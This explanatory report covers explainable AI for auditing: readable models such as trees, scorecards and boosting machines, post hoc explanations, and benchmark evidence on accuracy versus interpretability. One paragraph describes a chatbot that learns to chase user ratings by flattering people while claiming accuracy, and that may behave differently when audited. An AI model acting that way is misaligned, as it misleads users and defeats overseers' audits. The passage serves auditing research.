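# Explainable AI for auditing systems: finding bias and hidden objectives, and what interpretability costs in accuracy

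## What explanations are for, and what an audit looks for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of why machine-learning systems produce the outputs they do. Some of its methods produce models simple enough to read like a scorecard, while others leave an unreadable system unchanged and try to explain its behaviour from outside. A doctor might want an explanation before overruling a diagnosis, and someone refused a bank loan might want one to contest the decision. An auditor, by contrast, has to check whether a system does what its owner says it does, and find whatever the owner left out or never noticed.

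### Trained models and black boxes

A trained model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan. It collects records of old loans, each with some features (income, debts, late payments) and a label (whether the borrower repaid). A training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the formula's outputs match the labels as closely as possible, so no one writes down a rule for who deserves credit. The bank then checks the formula on loans it kept out of training and, if the error is low, starts using it on new applicants.

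Sometimes the finished formula is easy to follow. In a linear model each feature x has one weight w, and the score is the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … , so anyone can see how much one more late payment changes the score. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models by logistic regression, a method of this sort, and gives interpretability as a reason. A deep neural network also computes weighted sums, but it applies a nonlinear function to the results, feeds them into further sums and repeats this through many layers. An auditor can inspect every number in the network, but nobody can say what most of them are for.

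*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for people to follow and for functions that a company keeps secret. An auditor should distinguish the two, because a court order can force a company to disclose a secret model but can't make a complicated one easier to understand. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, is a black box because it is proprietary. Rudin points out that it needs more than 130 inputs, so if the people filling in the survey get one entry in a hundred wrong, more than half of all surveys will contain a mistake, and an outsider has little chance of seeing how the mistake affected the score. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recounts that during the California wildfires of 2018,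 Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model, so people checking whether the air was safe to breathe were relying on a formula they could not see.

### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

A model is interpretable if its own parts serve as the explanation. Researchers disagree about how much of the model a person must be able to understand. Lipton calls a model simulatable if someone could work through every step from input to prediction in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. His third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns only the training procedure, for example a proof that it will always converge to a unique solution.

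*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) treats linear regressions and decision trees as always simulatable and neural networks as never so. Lipton disagrees, and he seems to be right, because a large decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact network. Even a single weight can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity (presumably because frail people get vaccinated more). An auditor therefore learns very little from a developer's documentation that a model is a decision tree, and has to check how big the tree is and whether its inputs mean anything. A decade after Lipton, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as ill-defined, and it caps the depth of its ordinary decision trees before treating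 them as readable.

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to an existing model. Craven and Shavlik described an early example from the 1990s, a program called TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN generates inputs, records how a neural network classifies each one, and grows a small decision tree that imitates the network. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of data in the lower branches, where few training examples remain, but TREPAN can always generate more inputs and use the network to label them. Its tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases for heart-disease records and 85.7% for a DNA task.

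Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, and it requires more than agreement on outputs. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history and does not use race as an input. Both features correlate with race in all the data sets she has worked with, so an explanation that imitates the model fairly accurately could use the rule that the model predicts arrest for people who are black. That explanation would match most of the model's predictions but give a false account of how the model calculates them.

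Rudin goes further, arguing that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that was right everywhere would equal the model and could replace it. This doesn't quite follow, since a summary can leave things out without being false. Lipton allows that post hoc explanations may convey something useful without showing the mechanism, and people explain their own decisions without showing how their brains produced them. Still, before accusing a company, an auditor needs to know whether the evidence describes the company's model or an imitation of it.

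Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as an applicant's score being too low because of a high debt ratio. A global explanation covers the whole model, such as how the score changes with debt across all applicants. An applicant who wants to appeal needs a local explanation. An auditor can start with local explanations but needs more than these, because even if a hundred refusals look sensible, the model may still apply a strange rule to other applicants.

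### Four faults behind a good score

Even when a model predicts well on loans it has never seen, people may need to know how it does so. According to Lipton, people want interpretability when the formal objective of training, usually just low error, differs from what matters once the system is in use. He cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Such patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. The model's predictions matched the records, but using them to decide who could wait for treatment would have been dangerous.

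The term "hidden objective" covers at least four faults that audits look for, and "objective" means something different in each.

An accidental shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. If the horse pictures in a photo collection happen to carry a copyright tag, a model can score well on horses by detecting the tag. The term "hidden objective" hardly fits this case, because the developer chose a sensible objective, low error, and the model achieved it by a hidden method.

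A system can discriminate without using a forbidden feature if it uses proxies for that feature. Suppose a lender deletes ethnicity from its records but keeps the postcode, which in a segregated city carries much of the same information. The lender may sincerely want only to predict repayment, so "objective" has to mean the criterion the system applies in effect, whatever anyone intended. An audit looks for that criterion by comparing outcomes between groups.

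A developer may choose the wrong training target by mistake or to deceive. Lipton gives the example of hiring, where an employer wants productivity, ethics and legality but typically cannot optimise the last two directly. A comparison site would be deceptive if it promised customers the best insurance policy but trained its ranking on the commission each policy pays. Here "objective" literally means the quantity someone told the training algorithm to predict or maximise. Reading the model may not expose that quantity, however clear the model is, so the auditor has to find out what the label was.

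The last possibility is that the model acquired an aim in training that it does not disclose. A chatbot rewarded for answers that users rate highly may learn to pursue ratings, flattering people who are wrong while describing itself as trying to be accurate. In this case the objective is a disposition of the model that steers its behaviour in many situations, and it may not appear in any document because nobody chose it. It is also the hardest kind to audit, since the model could behave differently under examination. Researchers have started planting this kind of behaviour in language models to learn whether auditors can find it.

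### From MYCIN to the DARPA chart

Early AI programs were easier to question because people had written their rules. The standard example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how it worked. Whenever MYCIN asked for information, the doctor could type WHY. In the paper's sample session, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor's WHY makes it print the rule it is trying to use. The organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, so if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae family. Typing HOW traced any of those facts back to another rule or to something the doctor had entered earlier. MYCIN could do this because it kept a tree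 of its goals and recorded which rules it had tried for each and why any had failed. The explanation was close to a printout of the calculation, so faithfulness was not much of a worry.

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes trying to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and finding that its explanations left out too much. One rule withheld the antibiotic tetracycline from children under eight, but the program did not contain the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth. Nor could MYCIN justify considering one hypothesis before another, which often depended on the order in which people had entered the rules. A student could learn exactly what the program did without learning whether it was sensible. Auditors of modern systems face the same limit even when their explanations are perfectly faithful.

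Models that learned from data then replaced hand-written rules, which had proved expensive to build and brittle in practice, and the printed rules disappeared as explanations. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that neural networks might never reach their full potential without some ability to explain. But their accuracy was already a reason to accept the opacity. On all four data sets that Craven and Shavlik tried, networks were more accurate than decision trees that a standard algorithm had learned directly from the data. On the heart records, the network scored 84.5% and the standard tree 71.0%. TREPAN's tree, which imitated the network, scored 81.8% on those records and was smaller than the standard tree. This suggests that at least some of the lost accuracy came from how the standard algorithm searched for a tree,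 not from trees being readable, though the data covered only 303 patients.

In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave the supposed trade-off its best-known form. Its call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), refers to an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. The programme's manager presented the plan the next day in slides with the same title (Gunning, 2016). A chart in the slides plots accuracy against explainability, with deep learning at the upper left, decision trees at the lower right, and other methods between them. The slides also list questions that users of an AI system cannot get answered, among them "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?"

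The programme began in May 2017. Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that eleven teams built explainable systems while another studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA had three strategies in mind: modifying deep networks so that they learned features people recognise, improving models that were already readable, and experimenting on a black box to infer an approximate readable model, much as TREPAN had done. Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart in 2019, and Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* still included a version in 2021.

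All these versions of the chart carry the word "notional" or have it in the accompanying text, and no data lie behind them. Rudin complains that the chart's axes have no units and that it looks like the result of an experiment nobody ran. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She calls the idea of a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, especially for structured data with meaningful features. Turek reports DARPA results in which a technique first developed for explanation raised accuracy on three sets of images by between 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points. This shows that work on explanation can sometimes improve accuracy. It doesn't refute the chart, because the method corrected an image classifier's first guesses and did not replace the classifier with a model that people can read.

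### Two claims, and the order of an auditor's work

Two claims come out of this history. The first is that explanations expose what a system is really doing, including things its owner did not declare. The second is that making a system explainable reduces its accuracy. If explanations don't expose what a system is doing, they don't justify even a small loss of accuracy. And if an explainable system can be as accurate as a black box, a company has a much weaker excuse for using a black box to decide who gets bail.

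An auditor with some say over the design would start by testing the second claim, building a readable model for the same task and measuring how much accuracy it loses, first on tables of data and then on images and text, where deep learning has its largest advantage. If the black box stays, the auditor tries to explain it from its inputs and outputs, then checks whether the explanation accurately describes the model. The auditor can then look for shortcuts, discrimination and a wrongly chosen target. Some owners will try to mislead the auditor, so the kind of access they grant matters. With a language model, the auditor may also examine its internal states and the reasons it writes out. The audit itself then needs testing, both on models in which researchers have planted something to find and on the people who receive the explanations, to see whether the explanations help them catch more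 errors.

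## Building a model that can be read directly

An auditor with some influence over a system's design should first find out how well a readable model can perform. An algorithm that only minimises error won't necessarily produce one. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe how a developer can restrict the model to a readable form, or minimise error plus a penalty for whatever makes the model hard to read. A constant C sets how much accuracy the developer would give up for a simpler model. The methods below suit tabular data, where each column, such as age or income, means something on its own.

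### Trees, scorecards and formulas

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions (is the applicant's income above £30,000?), and each path ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. Sparse-tree methods look for the tree that minimises

error + C × (number of leaves)

With C at 0.01, an extra leaf has to cut the error rate by more than one percentage point to be worth adding. The number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth, so most algorithms since the 1980s have been greedy. They choose the question that looks best at the top, then the best one below it, and never revise a choice. Rudin and colleagues show a greedy tree with 16 leaves that does worse on new cases than an optimal tree with nine.

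*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that optimal trees can take a hundred times longer to find than greedy ones. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) noticed that greedy choices do most of their harm near the top of the tree. Their algorithm therefore searches the upper levels thoroughly and makes greedy choices near the leaves. On a set of bicycle-rental records, it took about ten seconds, compared with about a thousand for an optimal method, and lost almost no accuracy.

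A scoring system is even easier to use. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for sleep apnoea, which gives 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if the index is at least 40, and −6 for being female. Anyone who scores more than 1 should be tested. A reader can work through the whole model without a computer and see how it affects different groups. A man qualifies for testing with any one of the risk factors, while a woman needs 8 points from them. Readers can find that gap without running an experiment, though doctors would have to say whether it is justified.

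Rounding a linear model's weights to whole numbers, the obvious way to build a scorecard, can greatly reduce accuracy. If the weights are 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and many more small values, rounding keeps the first two and sets the rest to zero, even though together they may have mattered a good deal. A program called RiskSLIM instead searches for small whole-number weights that predict well, and hospitals use one of its scorecards in intensive care. RiskSLIM can take an hour on a few thousand records with a few dozen features.

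Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data. Kepler did this by hand when he found, in Tycho Brahe's observations, that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's radius. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes PySR, a program that searches by a sort of evolution. PySR starts with short random formulas such as 3.2 + x₁. It draws a few at random, usually copies the one that scores best, and alters the copy, for example by changing a plus to a times or inserting a piece of another formula. The altered copy replaces the oldest formula in the population. Every so often PySR also simplifies the algebra and tunes the constants. It doesn't simplify at every step because a useless formula can lead to a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but changing one x to y gives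 x·x − x·y.

PySR measures a formula's complexity by counting its variables, constants and operators. It returns the most accurate formula it found at each level of complexity, and the user has to choose among them. Symbolic regression counts as simulatable because anyone can put numbers into a short formula and get the prediction. However, following the arithmetic may not mean understanding the formula. Cranmer points out that the dilogarithm function looks ordinary to a particle physicist but very strange to someone who studies fluids.

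Some methods use an algorithm that a reader can follow but produce a model that they can't. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, would predict whether a loan applicant will repay by finding the most similar past borrowers and checking whether most of them repaid. The rule is short, but the model's behaviour depends on the entire table of past loans, which no one can keep in mind all at once.

### Additive models

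An additive model is too large to simulate in most cases, but a reader can take out one part and understand it alone. It has the form

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability p of yes. The link function g converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added. For probabilities, this is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The baseline is b₀. Each fⱼ is a curve that converts the value of one feature into points. The last sum adds terms for a few selected pairs of features, and a developer can draw these terms as heat maps. Logistic regression is the special case with no pairs and only straight lines. Curves are often more realistic. For example, a straight line cannot show that both low and very high temperatures are dangerous for a pneumonia patient.

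In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained such a model to predict deaths from pneumonia. About one patient in ten died, which gives a baseline log-odds of −2.197. Take a patient aged 86 with a fever above 41.5°C and a history of asthma. The age curve adds 0.35 and the fever adds roughly 1. The asthma term is negative, for reasons that come below, and −0.30 will do as an illustrative value. If everything else about the patient contributes zero, the sum is

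−2.197 + 0.35 + 1.00 − 0.30 = −1.147

and the probability of death is

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.147) ≈ 0.24

These contributions are the calculation itself, so they don't require a separate method such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a black box's output. But they add up in log-odds, not in probability. Being 86 adds 0.35 to the log-odds, which raises an otherwise average patient's risk from 10% to about 14%, but raises the risk of someone already at 50% to about 59%.

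### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

Statisticians have fitted additive models since the 1980s, usually with smooth curves called splines. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as free software, builds each curve out of many tiny trees. For the bank's loan model the procedure would go like this:

1. Start with flat curves, so that every applicant gets the same prediction.
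2. Compute the error for each past borrower. If someone defaulted and the model gave that a probability of 0.2, the error is 0.8.
3. Fit a very small tree to these errors using income alone. It might split borrowers at £30,000 and assign one number to each side.
4. Multiply those numbers by a small learning rate, such as 0.04, and add them to the income curve.
5. Recompute the errors and do the same for debts, then late payments, and so on through all the features.
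6. Go round again, often thousands of times, until predictions on held-out borrowers stop improving.

At the end, the trees for income add up to a single curve, which the software stores as a lookup table. The software repeats the procedure on different samples of the data and averages the results. The spread of the results across samples gives error bars for each curve.

The rotation and the small steps matter when features overlap. Income and debts, for example, carry some of the same information. If the algorithm fitted income first in one large step, it would credit income with all the shared information, and debts would look irrelevant. Because it cycles through the features in thousands of small steps, it splits the credit between them, and their order makes no difference.

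After fitting the single-feature curves, the algorithm freezes them, ranks all possible pairs of features by how well they match the remaining errors, and fits the best few by the same rotation, as Caruana (2020) outlines in a tutorial. In the pneumonia model, one such pair was age and cancer. Risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer the youngest were at the highest risk.

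### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate program on the same project learned readable rules, including the pattern Lipton cites, that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

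The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, but they thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that people with asthma probably watch their breathing and seek help sooner. So the models had learned the risk for people who get fast, aggressive treatment, but the hospital wanted to use the models to decide who should get that treatment.

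The researchers could have corrected the neural network's finding that asthma was protective, for example by retraining it without the asthmatic patients or removing the asthma feature. But they worried about what else it might have learned. If pregnant women also received extra care, the network might have rated them low-risk, and nobody would have known until the hospital began sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but it had a single asthma weight that anyone could find and change.

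Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues took the project's records of 14,199 patients, trained their additive model on 9,847 of them and kept the rest for testing. The model had graphs for 46 single features and ten pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the rule learner had not picked up. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 because no patients had recorded values in that range. Whoever recorded the data had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

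A developer can repair the asthma term by deleting it, which raises the predicted risk for the patient in the worked example from 24% to 30%, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises predicted risk. Setting the term to +0.30 would put the same patient's predicted risk at 37%. Deleting a term does not change the average prediction, because the algorithm centres each term on zero across the training patients. Developers can also repair the shape of a curve. Predicted risk fell after age 100, where there were hardly any patients, and Caruana (2022) removed the dip by forcing the curve never to go down.

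Caruana advises against deleting the asthma column before training, probably because correlated features such as wheezing would absorb part of the effect and make it harder to find. The documentation for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* similarly warns against forcing a curve to rise during training, since the algorithm may compensate through another feature. It recommends correcting the curve afterwards.

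The case is a good argument for readable models, but the repair is less scientific than it looks. Few if any of the asthmatic patients went without special care, so no one can tell from the records whether the right value for the asthma term is 0.3 or 1.5. Correcting the term could make the model less accurate on the old data. Caruana notes that the original model was better for an insurer forecasting deaths under normal treatment. Readers also had to know already that asthma is dangerous to spot the problem. They might not have noticed a misleading curve for an obscure blood test.

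### Equally accurate models that disagree

An additive model's curves show exactly how it makes predictions, but readers can easily mistake them for facts about the world. Caruana and colleagues caution that if a developer adds or removes a feature and retrains the model, the curves for any correlated features will change. Using a different algorithm can also change the curves, even with the same data.

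Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of fitting additive models in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* On one data set, which covers 6,172 Florida defendants scored by COMPAS, they trained an ordinary EBM and a greedy version that updates whichever feature reduces the error most at each step. The two were almost equally accurate, but the ordinary EBM's curve for race showed a clear effect, while the greedy one's was nearly flat. Chang and colleagues explain that a greedy model can take the same information from stronger features that correlate with race. Someone who read only the greedy model could have concluded that race made no difference.

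It is hard to tell which model reflects the real causes. For an audit, the ordinary EBM seems the safer choice because it shows a possible problem that people can investigate. The greedy version also tended to predict worse for small groups. On census data about income, its loss (a measure of error) was 5% higher than the EBM's overall but 19% higher for the smallest racial category, which had 271 people.

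This now matters in practice to anyone auditing an EBM, because InterpretML has mixed greedy steps into the rotation by default since February 2024. Its regression settings use ten greedy steps for every rotating one. According to the documentation, this can improve accuracy and may change the curves. Chang and colleagues tested a purely greedy version, so the new default may hide less than theirs did. Still, an auditor should ask which version and settings produced the curves, and could retrain with the greedy steps turned off.

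Smooth curves can also hide problems in the data. In a set of intensive-care records, healthier patients often had no measurement of how well oxygen passed into their blood, and someone had filled the gaps with the average value, 332. The EBM's curve drops sharply at exactly 332, which reveals the problem. A spline can't bend that sharply, so it spread the drop across a wide range and underestimated the risk for patients with real measurements in that range. But when Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from smooth curves, tree-based models found jumps that did not exist, so a jump is a good reason to check the data but weak evidence of anything else.

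Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based additive models. Caruana, a co-author, helped create the EBM, which came only third in their test of how well each method recovered known curves. A cautious auditor would fit several kinds of model and take seriously any worrying effect that appears in even one of them.

Decision trees have the same difficulty. From home-equity loan records, Babbar and colleagues produced 542 trees, 528 of which were within 0.01 of the best possible score for error plus penalty. A bank could show an auditor any of those 528 and truthfully say that it was close to the best possible for a tree of that kind.

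### Too many curves to read

A doctor could read the pneumonia model's 56 graphs in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model with 3,956 features and 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, rather than presenting the whole model. For one patient, four of the six terms counted earlier hospital stays, and for another all six were drugs, several of them for cancer.

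The paper describes this model as intelligible, and it may be for a doctor with one patient, since often fewer than a hundred terms matter for any individual. An auditor has a harder task because they must consider all the patients. Sorting the terms by importance helps, but an effect that matters only for a rare group can end up near the bottom of the list and be missed.

Pairs of features make the model even harder to read. Forty-six features have 1,035 possible pairs. The pneumonia model used ten, but InterpretML's current default for regression would add about 41. Each pair also makes the single-feature curves less informative. For example, someone who reads the age curve but forgets the pair of age and cancer will get the risk wrong for young cancer patients. *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* (Charran, 2023) reports that EBMs can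 pick spurious pairs when features are redundant, or let one feature dominate all the pairs. A developer can limit the number of pairs or leave them out, but usually loses a little accuracy.

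## Measuring the accuracy given up on tabular data

Suppose an auditor builds a readable model for a bank, and the bank replies that its black box predicts better. Only comparing the two models' accuracy on the bank's own data can show whether the bank is right, and that comparison is easy to do badly.

### A fair comparison

Both models need equally careful tuning. Most learning algorithms have settings, such as the depth of a tree or the size of each learning step. A black box with well-chosen settings may beat a readable model with default ones, even if the two are equally good at their best. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) handle this well in *TabArena*, a public benchmark for tabular data. For most kinds of model, they try the default settings and 200 random alternatives, and choose between them by cross-validation. They divide the training data into eight parts and test on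 each part in turn after training on the other seven, so the final test cases don't influence the choice. On tables with fewer than 2,500 rows, they repeat everything on 30 different splits into training and test data, because luck matters more in small samples.

It also helps to know which increase in complexity improves accuracy. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, moving on to an additive model, and measuring the improvement each time. A bank that has only compared its black box with logistic regression hasn't shown that it needs a black box, since an additive model, which fits a curve to each feature, might be just as accurate.

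Both models should then predict the same held-out cases, so that the auditor can compare their errors on each one. In an example with 10,000 past applicants, both models are right about 8,440 and both are wrong about 900. Only the readable model is wrong about another 360, and only the black box is wrong about the remaining 300. The error rates are therefore 12.6% for the readable model and 12.0% for the black box, a gap of 0.6 percentage points.

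McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired errors, uses only the 660 applicants on whom exactly one model was wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these cases would be like a coin toss, and the auditor would expect about 330 errors from each. The test statistic is

z = (360 − 300) / √(360 + 300) ≈ 2.3

A difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 0.1 to 1.1 points. If the auditor had ignored the pairing and treated the two error rates as coming from separate groups of applicants, z would have been only 1.3, and the gap could have been attributed to chance.

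A high z means that a gap is probably real, but the gap may still be too small to matter. With a million applicants and the same rate of disagreement, a gap of 0.06 points would give the same z. The test also counts wrongly refused and wrongly granted loans equally, and it compares only two trained models, either of which might do slightly better or worse if the bank retrained it. The auditor should examine the 660 cases as well as count them. If most of the readable model's extra errors involve, say, self-employed applicants, adding one term to the model may remove them.

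### Breiman's claim and Rudin's

The classic statement of the trade-off is *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), in which Leo Breiman, who invented random forests (averages of many decision trees), wrote that accuracy and simplicity are usually in conflict. He graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He advised getting the most accurate model first and then trying to understand it. But the trees he had in mind were built by greedy algorithms, and explainable boosting machines (EBMs) did not exist yet.

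Rudin's position is narrower than the word "myth" suggests. She claims that on well-prepared structured data with meaningful features, complex classifiers often do no better than much simpler ones. In a later survey, Rudin and colleagues say that most algorithms have similar accuracy on tabular data.

They also object to how researchers usually measure the gap. Most benchmarks use static data sets, in which nobody cleans the data or changes the measure of success after seeing what a first model learned. In a real project, someone who reads the model may notice faulty records, like the zero heart rates in the pneumonia data, correct them and retrain, and accuracy may improve by more than the original gap. This seems right, but the company could use a readable model to clean its data and then train a black box on the clean version. The argument therefore supports building a readable model more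 strongly than deploying one.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin's main theoretical argument uses another idea from Breiman's article, the Rashomon effect, which is that very different models can be almost equally accurate. Breiman named it after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. With 30 variables, for example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five for a regression, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest.

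The Rashomon set is the set of all models f, within some family, whose loss L (average error) is within a small margin ε of the best model f* in that family:

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Rudin argues that if the data allow a large set of good models, at least one of them is likely to be readable. Babbar and colleagues found such a set of 528 near-optimal trees for home-equity loans.

Noisy data make the set larger. Suppose random accidents reverse the outcome for a fraction ρ of borrowers, so that some who would have repaid lose their jobs and some who would have defaulted inherit money. A model that would have erred at rate e now errs at rate

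ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

and the gap between any two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. If accidents reverse 20% of outcomes, a gap of 2 points becomes 1.2. With ε set at 1.5 points, the worse of the two models was outside the Rashomon set before and is inside it now. This is probably one reason why simple models do so well at predicting loan defaults and arrests, which depend heavily on events after the prediction.

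An auditor should still ask where the noise comes from. If the outcomes themselves are random, the black box is only 1.2 points better. If clerks recorded some outcomes wrongly, the black box is still 2 points better at predicting what happened, but the errors make its measured advantage smaller.

The argument makes a good readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose a table has three yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally common, and the answer is yes if an odd number of the features are yes and no otherwise. No single feature or pair of features carries any information about the answer, so an additive model does no better than chance, even if it includes every pair. A tree with eight leaves gets every case right, but with 20 such features it would need more than a million leaves. Real tables are rarely this extreme, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised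 Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance on data sets dominated by high-order interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on several others.

The definition also depends on the best model found so far. If a new method lowers the smallest error achieved, a readable model that was within ε of the best may no longer be.

### What the comparisons found

Older evidence mostly favours Rudin. *General Pitfalls* cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a well-known collection of data sets. Suppose that always guessing the more common outcome is wrong in 30% of cases and the best complex model is wrong in 10%. A simple model that achieved 90% of that improvement would be wrong in 12%. The extra two percentage points of error would be acceptable to some banks but too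 high for some hospitals.

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven modern additive models with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned all the models extensively, for a total of 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. Black boxes could still be somewhat better on average, because a tie between an additive model and the best black box on a few data sets is enough to refute a strict trade-off.

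*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more data, with 16 readable methods and 216 data sets, but it includes no black boxes and so cannot measure the accuracy gap between the two. It does show how much accuracy can depend on the choice of readable model. On the 137 regression data sets, where the task is to predict a number, EBMs ranked first, symbolic regression was close behind, and plain linear models were well below both. On the 79 classification data sets, where the task is to predict a category, EBMs had a slight lead and most of the other methods overlapped. The researchers could predict which method would win from properties of the data, such as the number of rows and how nearly linear the relationships were, for regression but not for classification. A developer predicting a yes-or-no outcome therefore has to try several readable models, and a bank that gave up after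 trying one has weak evidence of a trade-off between readability and accuracy.

Obster found a trade-off on bicycle-traffic data from four cities, where more interpretable methods predicted significantly less well. This is a counterexample to the claim that the trade-off is a myth, but it concerns one kind of problem. A correlation across many methods also doesn't show how much less accurate the best interpretable method was than the black box. A linear model with poor predictions would strengthen the correlation even if an additive model predicted as well as the black box.

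The gap can vary widely between data sets. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports results on seven data sets for logistic regression, single decision trees and XGBoost, a popular black box that adds up many trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The results are F1 scores, which balance false alarms against missed cases and have a maximum of 1. On data about 1,000 credit applicants, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On a task of recognising phases of hand gestures, the better of the two simple models scored 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638. The comparison included no additive model, so the second gap may overstate the accuracy given up for readability. The contrast still fits Rudin's condition about meaningful features, since a credit applicant's savings mean more to a reader than a single measurement of a moving hand.

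### How the frontier moved

Most of these comparisons used black boxes that were standard several years ago. TabArena is more current because its maintainers keep adding new models to a public leaderboard. It began in 2025 with 16 models and 51 data sets that the maintainers selected by hand from 1,053. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard's results from October 2026, when it had 99 entries, some of them the same model with different amounts of tuning.

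TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system that chess uses. Each data set serves as a match between every pair of models, and a model with a lead of d points should win a share of its matches equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means winning about 91% of the time. The scale gives a random forest with default settings 1,000 points.

Elo counts wins but not their margins, so a model that always loses narrowly can have a very low rating. The leaderboard's second measure, improvability, accounts for the margins. It is the percentage by which the best model's error on a data set is lower than the given model's, averaged across data sets. A score of zero would mean that no other model did better on any data set.

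| Model | Elo, all 51 data sets | Improvability | Elo, 38 classification data sets | Elo, 13 regression data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, pretrained | 1,957 | 4.4% | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,368 | 17.7% | 1,375 | 1,451 |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21.2% | 1,268 | 1,105 |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1,209 | 20.8% | 1,225 | 1,212 |

The tuned EBM is about level with XGBoost on its default settings, so someone who tuned only the readable model could have concluded that there was no trade-off. Tuned LightGBM, a black box of the same type as XGBoost, leads the tuned EBM by 147 points, which means the EBM should win about 30% of their matches. In regression the EBM should win only about 12%, although that figure is very uncertain because it rests on 13 data sets. Tuned linear models, at 949 points, are much further behind.

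The difference in error between the EBM and LightGBM is small. For yes-or-no outcomes, the benchmark uses the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If a tuned EBM had an AUC of 0.900, the average improvability figures for classification suggest about 0.903 for tuned LightGBM and 0.918 for Kumo-Tabular. These are rough conversions from averages, and results on an individual data set could be quite different.

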